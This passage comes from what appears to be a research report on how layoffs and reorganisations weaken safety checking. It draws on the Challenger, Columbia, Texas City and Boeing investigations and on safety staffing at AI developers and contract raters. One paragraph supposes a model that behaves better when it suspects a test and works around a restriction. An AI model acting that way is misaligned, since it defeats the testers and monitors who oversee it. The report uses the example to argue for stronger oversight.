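An AI developer is probably more like the tyre company, because a model with an undiscovered flaw can earn as much as a safe one. The nuclear result would apply to AI developers only if unsafe models quickly cost them money, for example because an inspector could find the flaws and take the models out of use.

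## What happens when the people cut are the ones who check

A layoff can weaken safety even if everyone who remains feels secure and works carefully, because an organisation that cuts its inspectors loses their inspections. The best descriptions of this come from official investigations of major accidents, which often include staffing figures. They document individual cases but don't measure the effect of job cuts, and investigators can rarely prove that a larger staff would have prevented an accident.

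Cutting the people who check can weaken an organisation's checks in four ways. Too few people may remain to do them, and the people who understand the system may have left. Those who check may come to depend on the people they are checking. There may also be nobody to put together warnings that arrive in different places.

Three accidents illustrate these losses. In January 1986, hot gas leaked past a rubber O-ring sealing a joint in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. In February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas, killing its crew, after a piece of insulating foam struck it. In March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

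### Too few people to do the checks

Suppose a mechanic makes a mistake in one job out of 100, and an inspector catches nine mistakes out of ten. One job in 1,000 then leaves the factory with a fault. Without the inspector, one job in 100 does, and the mechanic would have to make a tenth as many mistakes to bring the rate back to one in 1,000.

Before the Challenger accident, very few people at NASA headquarters checked the shuttle. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that the chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the booster rockets, the safety workforce shrank while the number of flights grew.

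NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" after its first test flights, and apparently thought that routine flights would need less safety work. The commission considered this a mistake, because more flights meant more faults to track, and each fault could matter for the next launch. Staff had found O-ring erosion from the flight before Challenger's but had not yet entered it in the problem-tracking system when Challenger took off. Managers at an AI developer could make a similar mistake if several releases without an incident persuaded them that testing had become routine, although this is an inference.

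On the day of the Texas City refinery explosion, one operator was running three processing units from the control room. BP estimated that running them normally took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, and he also had to start up part of a unit, which needs far more attention. BP had merged two of these operator jobs into one in 1999, when it cut the refinery's fixed costs by nearly 25%, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 recommended a second operator for startups, and a supervisor raised the matter again five months before the explosion.

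For three hours, liquid flowed into the tower and none flowed out to storage. The operator's gauge showed a level of about 8 feet and falling when the true level was 158 feet. He was probably also exhausted, since he had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five to six hours a night.

A second operator might have noticed that nothing was leaving the tower, but might also have relied on the same faulty gauge. A separate alarm failed too, and the window for checking the level by eye was too dirty to use. BP had cut spending on maintenance as well as staff, so the explosion can't be blamed on the missing operator alone.

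### Losing the people who know the system

The number of people on duty matters less if none of them knows what to look for. On the morning of the explosion, the one supervisor who knew the unit left for a family emergency. The other supervisor on shift had little technical knowledge of it, and two technicians who knew it were working elsewhere in the refinery.

BP had also made it harder for new people to learn. Between 1998 and 2004 it halved its regional training budget, most of which went to Texas City, and cut the training staff from 28 to eight. Computer lessons replaced much of the classroom teaching. These lessons taught facts, such as which alarm belonged to which machine, but not how to work out what was going wrong. From 2000 the training department pressed for simulators in which operators could practise emergencies, but managers would not pay for them.

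NASA lost knowledge without compulsory layoffs. In the 1990s it cut its workforce by 25% through ordinary departures, early retirement and cash payments to people who agreed to leave, and it hired almost nobody. An employer that relies on people volunteering to leave has less control over which skills it loses. By 2000, studies of the agency were describing "serious skill imbalances and an overtaxed core workforce", as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recounts. NASA then stopped the cuts and announced that it would hire several hundred people.

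Layoffs also lead other people to resign. In 2008, the management researchers Charlie Trevor and Anthony Nyberg estimated that laying off 1% of a company's workforce was associated with a 31% higher rate of resignations afterwards. At that rate, a company of 1,000 people that normally has 100 resignations a year would have 131 after laying off ten people. The 31 extra resignations would be about three times the number of people laid off.

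This link may arise partly because people leave struggling companies anyway. But departures rose less at companies with fair procedures for handling employees' complaints, which suggests that people were also reacting to how their employer treated them.

After a layoff, the remaining employees who can most easily find another job are likely to resign first. They are often the people whose knowledge is hardest to replace, and managers may have been counting on them to stay. AI safety specialists have skills that other developers want, so a small layoff in a safety team could lead several of its best people to resign. This is an inference from other companies, and nobody has measured it at AI developers.

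### Losing the people who can say no

An inspector who depends on the people she inspects may find it hard to stop them. At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the head of quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of the shuttle's hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to the supervisors in charge of preparing shuttles for launch.

The safety staff had little part in the decision to launch Challenger. The day before the launch, NASA managers at Marshall held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, and nobody invited a safety representative. The commission that investigated the accident noticed that no witness had mentioned the safety staff in many hours of testimony.

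NASA responded by creating a separate safety office whose head reported to the top of the agency, but the Columbia investigators found that the office never received the direct authority the commission had recommended. Each shuttle centre kept its own safety staff, and the programmes they checked provided much of their funding.

A NASA programme with more money could buy more safety work from a centre. The shuttle programme's manager was responsible for its overall safety but had a safety staff of one. At the Johnson Space Center, a single official represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters at important points in the safety process, so one person was responsible for some of the checks these bodies were supposed to make on one another. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that chronic understaffing, poor management and this dependence on the programme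 left the safety organisation unable to do its job.

Inspection records may look excellent when inspectors cannot easily reject work. NASA's Kennedy Space Center cut the number of inspections required of government staff by more than 80%. Between October 2000 and early April 2003, its inspectors formally rejected work in only 20 of 141,127 inspections, or about one in 7,000. The investigators did not believe that the work was this good. Managers had discouraged inspectors from rejecting a contractor's work and told them to help fix it instead, so many faults were never recorded. Workers who hide injuries also cause under-reporting, but these inspectors were doing what their managers wanted.

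The investigators said these inspection problems were unrelated to the loss of Columbia, but the problems are good evidence that checking can deteriorate without anyone noticing.

BP's safety specialists lost influence when the company reorganised after merging with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner. Amoco had a central group that worked to prevent fires, explosions and leaks and reported to a senior vice president. BP broke up this group and spread its work among different parts of the company. This saved money, but an independent panel that examined BP's refineries concluded that it had produced "a number of weak process safety voices" who could not influence major decisions.

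### Losing sight of the whole

Even if everyone does their own job well, an organisation can miss a danger that is visible only when someone combines their findings. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is a clear example. On the first nine shuttle flights, NASA found one damaged or leaking O-ring in the type of joint that later failed. From the tenth flight to the 25th, which was Challenger's last, more than half the flights had such a problem. NASA had the data, but nobody put it together, although the head of quality at its Marshall Space Flight Center later said that the pattern "just jumps off the page at you" when viewed properly.

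Looking for such trends was part of the safety staff's job. The managers of the whole shuttle programme were best placed to act on them, but in 1983 NASA stopped requiring its project offices to report flight safety problems to those managers. The safety director at Johnson had requested the change to streamline the system. In 1984 and 1985, none of Marshall's monthly problem reports went to the programme managers.

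NASA had also let a useful committee disappear, a loss that would barely show in the staffing figures. Its crew safety panel brought together engineers, managers and astronauts, and met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. When the chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged the panel into a group that did not take over its membership or functions.

In the decade before the Columbia accident, NASA cut its shuttle staff most deeply at headquarters, which was supposed to oversee all the centres.

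| People working on the shuttle | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA headquarters staff | 120 | 12 | −90% |
| NASA staff at Marshall | 874 | 337 | −61% |
| NASA staff at Kennedy | 1,373 | 615 | −55% |
| NASA staff at Johnson | 1,330 | 738 | −45% |
| Contractors' staff | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| Everyone, including smaller NASA sites | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |

Some of the headquarters work moved to Johnson in 1996, so not all of it was lost. But the head of the shuttle programme at headquarters argued that the move brought back the flawed structure that existed before the Challenger accident, and resigned over it.

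BP's senior executives lost sight of the danger at Texas City partly because they judged safety by personal injuries, such as falls. The refinery had a good record on these, which counted towards managers' bonuses. But a 2002 study found that it had leaked flammable material more than 80 times in two years. The 2004 safety summary for BP's chief executive described "real advancements" and left out three major incidents and three deaths at Texas City that year. Nine managers had run the refinery since 1997, so few stayed long enough to see a slow decline.

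An AI developer could lose its overview in a similar way. A tester might notice that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, and a colleague monitoring the model inside the company might see it work around a restriction. Each finding could look minor on its own. If the company has laid off the person who read both reports, nobody may connect the findings, even though testing and monitoring continue.

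### Boeing

In 2019 Boeing planned to cut the number of quality inspectors in the Seattle area from just over 3,000 to little more than 2,000 within two years, according to The Herald's *Boeing revamps quality control*. The inspectors were a "second set of eyes" who signed off each job after a mechanic finished it. Boeing wanted to remove thousands of checks it considered unnecessary and rely more on precise machines and on tasks designed to be harder to get wrong.

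Boeing's plan could have been safe. In the earlier example, redesigning the task so that the mechanic made one mistake in 1,000 instead of one in 100 would fully make up for losing the inspector. The inspectors doubted that Boeing had achieved anything like this, and pointed to a recent quality audit that had missed one of its targets (Gates, 2019, *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts*). They also had an interest in keeping their jobs, though Boeing intended to move them to other work (The Hill, *Despite 737 scrutiny, Boeing pushing ahead with plan to replace inspectors*). The machinists' union warned that the plan would put a heavier burden on mechanics, GeekWire reported.

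In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a Boeing 737 during an Alaska Airlines flight. Nobody died. The accident can't easily be blamed on the plan to cut inspectors, because Boeing said afterward that it had increased the number of inspectors on its commercial aircraft by 20% since 2019. Boeing either did not complete the cuts or later reversed them. A company that replaces experienced inspectors with a larger number of new ones can still lose knowledge, but Boeing's figure does not show whether this happened.

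The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, reported in 2025 that factory workers had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without refitting four bolts. Nobody had recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check the panel. Only one of the 24 people on the door team had opened such a panel before, and he was on holiday. The board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight. Boeing had lost many experienced workers during the pandemic, but we cannot tell from the investigation how likely the mistake would have been if they had stayed.

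The accident therefore had more to do with lost knowledge than with too few inspectors. Fear of retaliation may have been a separate problem at Boeing. In February 2024, an expert panel convened by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, reported that employees doubted they could raise concerns without retaliation. The panel paid particular attention to Boeing engineers who check aircraft designs for the FAA. Boeing had changed whom these engineers reported to in order to protect them, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate through the engineers' pay and the rankings that decide who loses work first.

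Boeing's employees had by then lived through many rounds of cuts. Leon Grunberg, Sarah Moore and Edward Greenberg surveyed them repeatedly from the late 1990s to 2006. In one analysis of 1,244 employees, those with more experience of layoffs felt less secure, were less clear about what their jobs involved, and were more likely to want to leave. They also reported more depression and poorer health. The researchers found that people did not become hardened to layoffs. The surveys did not measure how well employees built aircraft.

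Later in 2024 Boeing announced 17,000 job cuts, which its chief executive attributed to overstaffing (Fortune, 2024). Engineers were among the first to lose their jobs. The total does not show which jobs were unnecessary, so it cannot establish that the company was overstaffed.

### Cuts to safety staff at X

The closest case at a technology company is X, formerly Twitter. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 and quickly laid off much of its staff. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, legally required the company to provide figures and published them in January 2024.

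By the end of May 2023, X had 30% fewer people working on "trust and safety", which means protecting users from abuse and illegal material. The number of engineers doing this work had fallen 80%, from 279 to 55, and the number of moderators X employed directly had fallen from 107 to 51. X was taking 20% longer to respond to users' reports of hateful posts, and 75% longer to respond to reports about private messages.

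These figures are unusually useful because they show staffing and performance at the same company before and after the cuts. The slower responses are consistent with simply having fewer staff. But X was also changing its rules and had let thousands of banned users return, so staff may have had more reports to handle. The figures also measure only delay, so they do not show how many more people suffered abuse.

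Safety work at an AI developer would be harder to measure than the handling of reports about hateful posts. Users who report a post can see when the answer is late, but a delay in finding an unknown flaw is harder to see because no one is waiting for the result.

### Do investigators blame staff cuts too easily?

Accident investigators start from a disaster and look back at what came before it, so they do not visit companies that made the same cuts and had no accident, such as the American nuclear plants that cut staff without becoming measurably less safe. Suppose 50 out of 100 refineries cut their staff, and one refinery in each group explodes. The cuts made no difference to the accident rate, but investigators at the refinery that cut staff would find overworked operators and ignored warnings, and would probably blame the cuts.

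The shuttle's accident record does not show that staff cuts made flights more dangerous. NASA lost one shuttle in the first 25 flights and one in the next 88, although it cut its workforce heavily during the second period. But it had also redesigned the joint that failed in the first accident, and two accidents are too few to tell whether the risk rose or fell.

Some people warned about the cuts before the accidents. In 1995 José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton that NASA was creating the biggest threat to shuttle crews since Challenger. NASA's engineers and its contractor's engineers checked each other's work, and Garcia feared that NASA would remove its own team to save money. The director of Kennedy later threatened to resign over cuts to his staff, especially safety staff. At BP, the head of another refinery refused to make the full 25% cut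 in 1999 because he considered it unsafe.

But other experts disagreed at the time. A 1994 review found that NASA had made its early cuts mainly by becoming more efficient, and in 1996 NASA's safety advisory panel concluded that handing more of the work to a contractor had not created unacceptable risks. People object to most job cuts, and nobody counts the warnings that turn out to be wrong.

The evidence is more convincing when investigators can link a particular cut to a particular missing check. Texas City is the strongest case by this standard, because BP removed an operator's job, its own reviewers called for a second operator during startups, and one overloaded operator then missed the danger during a startup. Challenger is also a fairly strong case, because NASA had reduced the safety staff whose job included looking for trends. The link is weaker for Columbia, where investigators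 described many years of cuts but also blamed NASA's culture, its schedule and its long habit of accepting foam strikes. Even the strongest case shows only that staff cuts can contribute to a disaster, and is little help in estimating how often they do.

### Should safety staff have their own department?

A separate safety department may also make other staff less careful, because they expect it to catch their mistakes. Daniel Goldin, who ran NASA from 1992 to 2001, drew on a management theory that checks and balances were unnecessary and sometimes harmful, and that the people doing the work should be responsible for its quality. Boeing's plan to remove inspections relied on a similar idea.

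Whether this is a good reason to remove a check depends on how well the check works. Suppose having an inspector makes the mechanic careless, and mistakes rise from one in 100 jobs to two. An inspector who catches nine mistakes in ten leaves two faults in 1,000 jobs, compared with ten without an inspector. But one who catches only three in ten leaves 14, so the factory would be better off without her.

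Nobody knows what share of dangerous flaws AI testers catch. If they catch few, and the people who train models rely on them to find problems, a safety team could do more harm than good. Even then, improving the testing and making the people who train models share responsibility for safety would usually be better than cutting the team, because cutting it would not by itself make anyone more careful.

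The Columbia investigators wanted safety staff to be more independent, and pointed to the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which had never had a reactor accident. The programme's technical experts set the safety requirements and decide on exceptions, so safety is not left to a separate department. Other managers are responsible for costs and deadlines. The programme also preserves knowledge by keeping each director for at least eight years and recording the reason for every technical requirement.

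The investigators chose an organisation that had succeeded, so this example has the opposite selection bias to an accident investigation, which starts from a failure. The Navy also has money and discipline that few companies could match. Still, its arrangement avoids two problems that NASA had. Johnson had many safety staff, but they lacked expertise on the hardware that Marshall managed. Safety staff at Kennedy worked close to the hardware but reported to the people they were checking.

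A safety team's place in the company therefore matters less than who funds it, who can overrule it and who decides whether its members keep their jobs. An AI developer could place its testers in the teams that build models, where they would learn about problems early, if the managers of those teams could not cut the testers' budget, lay them off or waive a test. If those managers could do all three, a safety team moved into product teams, as OpenAI's reportedly was in 2026, could lose much of its independence even if every member kept their job.

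## How secure are the jobs of people who do safety work at AI developers?

Well-paid safety researchers at the leading AI developers have little reason to fear long unemployment, but their team, manager or duties will probably change. The contract workers who rate models' answers are much less secure and can lose their income without notice. Meta has also laid off employees who review products for privacy risks and employees who remove harmful content.

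Most of the evidence comes from news reports. These rarely show how many remaining staff feared for their jobs, and they miss small cuts that nobody leaks.

### Layoffs at Meta

Meta cut jobs twice in one week of October 2025. It first laid off about 600 people from its AI division, Superintelligence Labs. About 3,000 remained, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025), so the division lost roughly 17% of its jobs, close to the 20% that counted as a layoff in the study of aluminium plants.

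When Meta cut roughly 600 AI jobs in 2025, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told staff that in a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". A safety objection is one kind of conversation that slows a decision, but it is unclear how many of the 600 worked on safety. The cut did not mean that Meta needed fewer AI researchers in general. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) reports that it spared a newer group that included many highly paid recent hires. AP's *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025) reports that Meta encouraged affected staff to apply for its other vacancies.

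The second cut did include people who checked for risks. Meta let go more than 100 employees from its risk organisation, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and "integrity" risks, such as harmful content, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). CPO Magazine describes at least 100 people whom Meta either let go or moved to other jobs, so the number of layoffs may be smaller. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of privacy compliance, told staff that automated reviews were more accurate and reliable than manual ones, and that people could now concentrate on complex decisions. These employees reviewed Meta's products, which is different from testing AI models for dangerous abilities.

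A much larger round followed in April 2026, when Meta told its 78,000 employees that it would lay off about 10% of them on 20 May. Employees therefore waited a month to learn whether they would lose their jobs. The cuts reached integrity and cybersecurity teams, according to VCPost's *Meta Claims Layoffs Are Part of ‘Continued Effort’ To Run Operations* (2026). Meta said the savings would offset its other investments.

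Meta also moved 7,000 people to AI projects. Some employees called one of these transfers a "Draft" because they could not refuse it. But Meta promised that those who joined would be safe from the layoffs. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, acknowledged that "a tremendous number" of employees were anxious about their futures, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026).

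Meta executives had considered larger cuts. Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) reports that, in planning exercises, they explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%, with a second wave of changes in November. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, stopped planning for the November cuts just before the May layoffs began. He told staff that he expected no more company-wide layoffs that year, but Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, still described morale as low in September.

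Some Meta employees protested despite their anxiety. More than 1,000 signed a petition against a programme that tracked their work to train AI, and one engineer used his own name when urging colleagues to sign. But the signatories were just over 1% of the workforce, and employees who described the mood to reporters withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

### Layoffs at xAI

In September 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, laid off at least 500 data annotators, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). Annotators prepare and judge the examples a model learns from. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI lays off 500 employees from data annotation team* (2025) reports that the layoffs cut about a third of the team.

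xAI's annotators learned of the cut by email on a Friday night and immediately lost access to the company's systems. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) reports that xAI said it no longer needed most of its generalists and would hire ten times as many specialists, in fields that included safety. If it did so, xAI may have gained safety expertise while cutting jobs. The total number of layoffs is therefore a poor guide to how much safety work a company has lost.

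xAI cut more jobs in February 2026. Elon Musk, who runs the company, said that a reorganisation to improve speed had "required parting ways with some people", but gave no number and said that xAI was "hiring aggressively", according to Gairola (2026), in *Elon Musk Addresses xAI Exodus, Announces Reorganization*. In the same week Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who led research and safety, announced that he was leaving, as Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reported.

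It is unclear how many safety staff lost their jobs in that round. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that one former employee told The Verge there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship. If that is accurate, xAI may have had few safety staff left to lay off, but a disappointed former employee may exaggerate.

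Later departures are just as hard to classify. Wayt reports in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers left through layoffs, firings and resignations after SpaceX bought xAI in February. The total isn't broken down by type of departure, so it doesn't show how much reason the remaining staff had to fear a layoff.

### OpenAI's safety teams

Safety staff at OpenAI have mostly faced restructuring. In 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The team lasted less than a year. The table lists four teams, with dates from TNW, including its article *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

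| Team | End of the team | What its leaders did |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigned |
| Mission Alignment | February 2026, after 16 months | Joshua Achiam became "chief futurist" and later left |
| Preparedness | July 2026 according to the *Financial Times*; OpenAI denies it | Dylan Scandinaro took a new role at OpenAI |

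The first two teams ended when their leaders left, so a safety researcher whose manager resigns has some reason to wonder how long the team will last. However, the leaders may have resigned because they saw that their teams were losing support. When he left, Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised its safety work again. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and the company put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new job covers both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics argue that a safety team has less power to delay a product when it reports to the head of research.

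A few weeks later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. On 18 August OpenAI said that the team still existed, and that the company's research leaders for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

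The two accounts largely agree on who now does the work but differ on whether those people still form a team, which matters more for oversight than for job security. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but Scandinaro had led preparedness for only about five months when OpenAI gave him a narrower job studying AI that improves itself.

After the change, OpenAI still slowed development of its next model in early August because the model's cyber abilities had reached the "Critical" threshold in the company's safety framework. OpenAI has not said who decided this, so the slowdown does not show how much influence the former preparedness staff kept.

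Restructuring could still affect how people work, because workers who fear losing valued parts of their job also tend to follow safety rules less closely. OpenAI's safety staff have clearly been exposed to such losses, though it is less certain that they fear them. The *Financial Times* reported that repeated reorganisations had frustrated OpenAI's staff, but people can be frustrated by reorganisations without fearing further losses.

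### Dismissals and resignations

Dismissals affect far fewer people than layoffs, but they may discourage criticism more. Staff who remain after a layoff of 8,000 people learn little from it about how to avoid the next one. If a company fires someone who complained, however, colleagues may conclude that complaining could get them fired too, whatever the company's real reason.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. They said that safety staff would now be afraid to raise concerns, and OpenAI responded to that claim in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

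Many of the best-known departures were resignations. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports, for instance, that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns and later spoke at a protest outside its offices. Someone who resigns on principle can presumably manage without the job. But resignations provide no evidence about colleagues who share the same concerns and stay because they need the salary.

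### Will AI replace the people who check it?

AI developers are unusual because their employees build the technology that could replace them. In December 2025 Anthropic published a study of how AI was changing the work of its engineers and researchers. Anthropic surveyed 132 of them and conducted 53 interviews. Some worried that their work would eliminate their own jobs.

These people worked at a fast-growing company and worried mostly about the long term. That worry probably affects safety practice less than fear of a layoff next month. An engineer who expects AI to do her job in five years gains little by hiding a problem from her manager today. The study also covered technical staff in general, so it cannot show whether safety researchers worry more or less than their colleagues.

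Meta's cut to its risk reviewers is a more immediate example. Protti said Meta needed fewer people because software could now handle many routine decisions. According to CPO Magazine, another Meta executive, Rob Sherman, had described one of the company's tools more modestly, saying that it flagged the legal and policy requirements that applied to a product and that experts still made the decisions about risk.

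Automation threatens a reviewer's job less if she mostly judges unfamiliar risks than if she mostly matches products to rules. The same is probably true of people who test AI models. Someone who runs a standard set of questions and records the score is easier to replace than someone who works out what a new model might do that existing tests don't cover. This is an inference, and it may not hold for long if AI systems become good at designing tests.

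Companies may also blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* cites an argument that executives exaggerate AI's role in layoffs to please investors. At Meta, internal data suggested by May 2026 that AI agents were not delivering the productivity gains that the plan for smaller teams depended on. Employees cannot easily tell whether AI is the real reason for layoffs, and they may feel equally insecure either way.

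### Why researchers may have little to fear

Companies compete fiercely for people with AI safety researchers' skills, which is the strongest reason to doubt that these researchers fear for their jobs. Established developers have reportedly offered leading researchers cash pay from the high six figures into the millions of dollars, and Meta has reportedly made some offers worth hundreds of millions or more (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*).

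Even a researcher fired for alleged misconduct may find work immediately. In January 2026 the start-up Thinking Machines dismissed Barret Zoph, a cofounder, and told staff the reason was "unethical conduct". OpenAI announced the same day that it was hiring him, and an OpenAI executive said the company did not share Thinking Machines' concerns. Zoph is not a safety specialist, and few employees are as sought after as a cofounder. But some safety staff also move easily between developers, as Scandinaro did when OpenAI hired him from Anthropic in February.

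AI companies are also growing. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and Wayt reports that Meta and Thinking Machines hired people who had left xAI. This growth gives members of safety teams other places to work, although a company can grow without expanding its safety teams.

A generous severance package can reduce the fear further. When Meta laid off American employees in May 2026, it gave them 16 weeks' base pay plus two weeks for each year of service, and 18 months of health insurance. Someone with four years at the company would get 24 weeks' pay. If she found a similar job within that time, she would lose no salary, though she might lose unvested company shares.

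People seem to report more problems when losing their job would harm them less. A researcher with several job offers could recover from losing her job more easily than almost any factory worker, so she would probably hide fewer problems than evidence from factories suggests.

A safety researcher who could easily find another well-paid job still has something to lose by speaking up. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so she has few other places to work if she wants to study those models from the inside. She may also care more about staying with her colleagues, or about preventing a particular disaster, than about her income. Some people with those motives would speak up whatever the consequences, while others would stay quiet to keep influencing the company.

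### If money becomes short

The competition for researchers depends on developers having money to spend. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its market value was about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading. By the end of the month, it had fallen towards $1 trillion. OpenAI has confidentially filed to go public too and says it is streamlining.

A lower share price does not force a company to lay anyone off, and Anthropic was still far larger than it had been a year or two earlier. But it makes shares less useful for attracting staff, and public investors may press for lower costs. Managers at a listed AI developer might also be tempted to cut safety spending to meet a profit forecast, as managers in other industries may do.

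A general downturn would be worse for safety researchers than a cut at one company, because rivals can hire the testers that a single developer lays off. If investors lose confidence in the whole industry, several developers may cut jobs at once, leaving researchers without other offers. Researchers who speak freely in 2026 might then become more cautious, as factory workers appear to do in recessions.

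Safety staff may also have worse job options outside AI. In early 2026, the payments company Block cut about 40% of its workforce and the software maker Atlassian cut about 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety. A safety engineer who could once have counted on getting an ordinary software job may now face more competition for one.

Some employees also need their job to stay in the country. A worker on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled employees, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. Severance pay does not extend that period, so a researcher on this visa who received 24 weeks' pay would still face the 60-day limit. Meta's package included help with immigration, according to Quartz (2026), which suggests that the company expected some of the people it laid off to need it.

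High average pay can therefore hide large differences in what members of the same team risk by complaining. A citizen with savings and a permanent resident with two job offers may argue openly with a manager about a flaw, while a colleague on a visa who has found the same flaw waits for one of them to mention it. This is a plausible inference from research on what people risk by complaining, but it has not been documented at AI developers.

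### Contract raters

Contract raters' jobs are much more like those of the insecure workers in the studies. Raters compare a model's answers, rewrite poor ones and mark any that break the rules. Google buys this work from other companies, including GlobalLogic, which began building a team of "super raters" in 2023 and eventually had as many as 2,000.

*Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) reports that more than 200 of the contractors working on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning in August 2025. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, asked why and was told only that the project was ramping down. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed the contractors and were responsible for their working conditions.

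Raters hired directly by GlobalLogic earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22 for the same work. At $20 an hour, someone who needs ten weeks to find another full-time job loses $8,000 in wages. One rater said that nearly 80% of her colleagues on the project had contracts without benefits or paid leave. They had few of the protections that Meta offered its own employees.

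The raters also had reason to think that AI would take over their work. Internal documents suggest that GlobalLogic was using their ratings to build a system to rate answers automatically, so careful work might have ended their jobs sooner. Nobody has measured whether raters became less careful as a result.

According to Pavithran in *Google mass layoff*, a rater called Alex, who worked full-time at GlobalLogic, said that colleagues could not really organise because they feared losing their jobs if they talked. At least two workers complained to the US labour regulator that they had suffered retaliation. These disputes were about pay and conditions, but a worker who is afraid to mention her wages may also hesitate to say that the rating guidelines let dangerous answers through.

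Raters also face time pressure, as poultry plant workers do. In a *Guardian* article that the sociologist Antonio Casilli reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, one rater said that tighter time limits made her question the quality of her work. Insecure workers do sometimes speak up. The article also describes a worker at another contractor, Appen, who warned the US Congress in 2023 that the pace could make Google's chatbot "dangerous".

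The evidence on temporary workers in other industries is mixed, though in Italy insecure temporary workers reported their accidents more accurately than permanent staff. A rater who expects her project to end next month might likewise have little reason to hide a problem. But her manager works for a contractor that wants to keep Google as a customer, so the people who train the model may never hear of a problem she reports.

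## Raising safety concerns inside AI developers

Fear probably keeps some employees of AI developers from raising safety concerns, but nobody has measured how many, or whether layoffs deter more of them. The direct evidence consists of disputed dismissals, open letters and a few weak surveys. In other industries, people hide more problems when they could lose a job they need by reporting them. AI researchers can usually find another job quickly, which should weaken this effect. But developers pay them partly in shares, which they can lose along with the job.

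### The price of speaking up

An employee who loses her job after raising a concern loses pay while she looks for another one. She also loses her unvested equity, meaning shares that the company has promised her but that become hers only if she stays until a set date. The average loss she should expect is:

price of speaking up = added chance of losing the job × (unvested equity + pay lost while searching)

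Suppose a researcher who lost her job would forfeit $2 million of unvested equity and $200,000 of pay while looking for another. If complaining makes her five percentage points more likely to lose her job, her expected loss is 5% of $2.2 million, or $110,000. For a plant worker with no equity and $20,000 of pay at stake, the same increase in risk means an expected loss of $1,000.

These figures are invented, and five percentage points may be too high. The Austrian factory workers who had reported an accident were 0.15 percentage points more likely to lose their jobs each month, or about 1.8 points over a year. At that rate, the price would be about $40,000 for the researcher and $360 for the plant worker.

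A plant worker's smaller potential loss may still deter complaints more than an AI researcher's larger one. Of 100 plant workers who complain, 95 lose nothing by it and five lose $20,000 each, which could leave them unable to pay the rent. The researcher would lose far more money, but she probably has savings and could still pay her bills. Increases in US unemployment benefits led ordinary workers to file more safety complaints, even though the increases were tiny compared with the value of a researcher's shares.

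Finding a new job easily removes only part of what the researcher stands to lose. If a rival hires her the next day, she loses no pay, but the total falls only from $110,000 to $100,000 because she still loses her old shares. If the rival replaces three-quarters of them with new shares, the total falls to $25,000. But the new shares will probably have their own waiting period, so she will soon have something to lose at the new company too.

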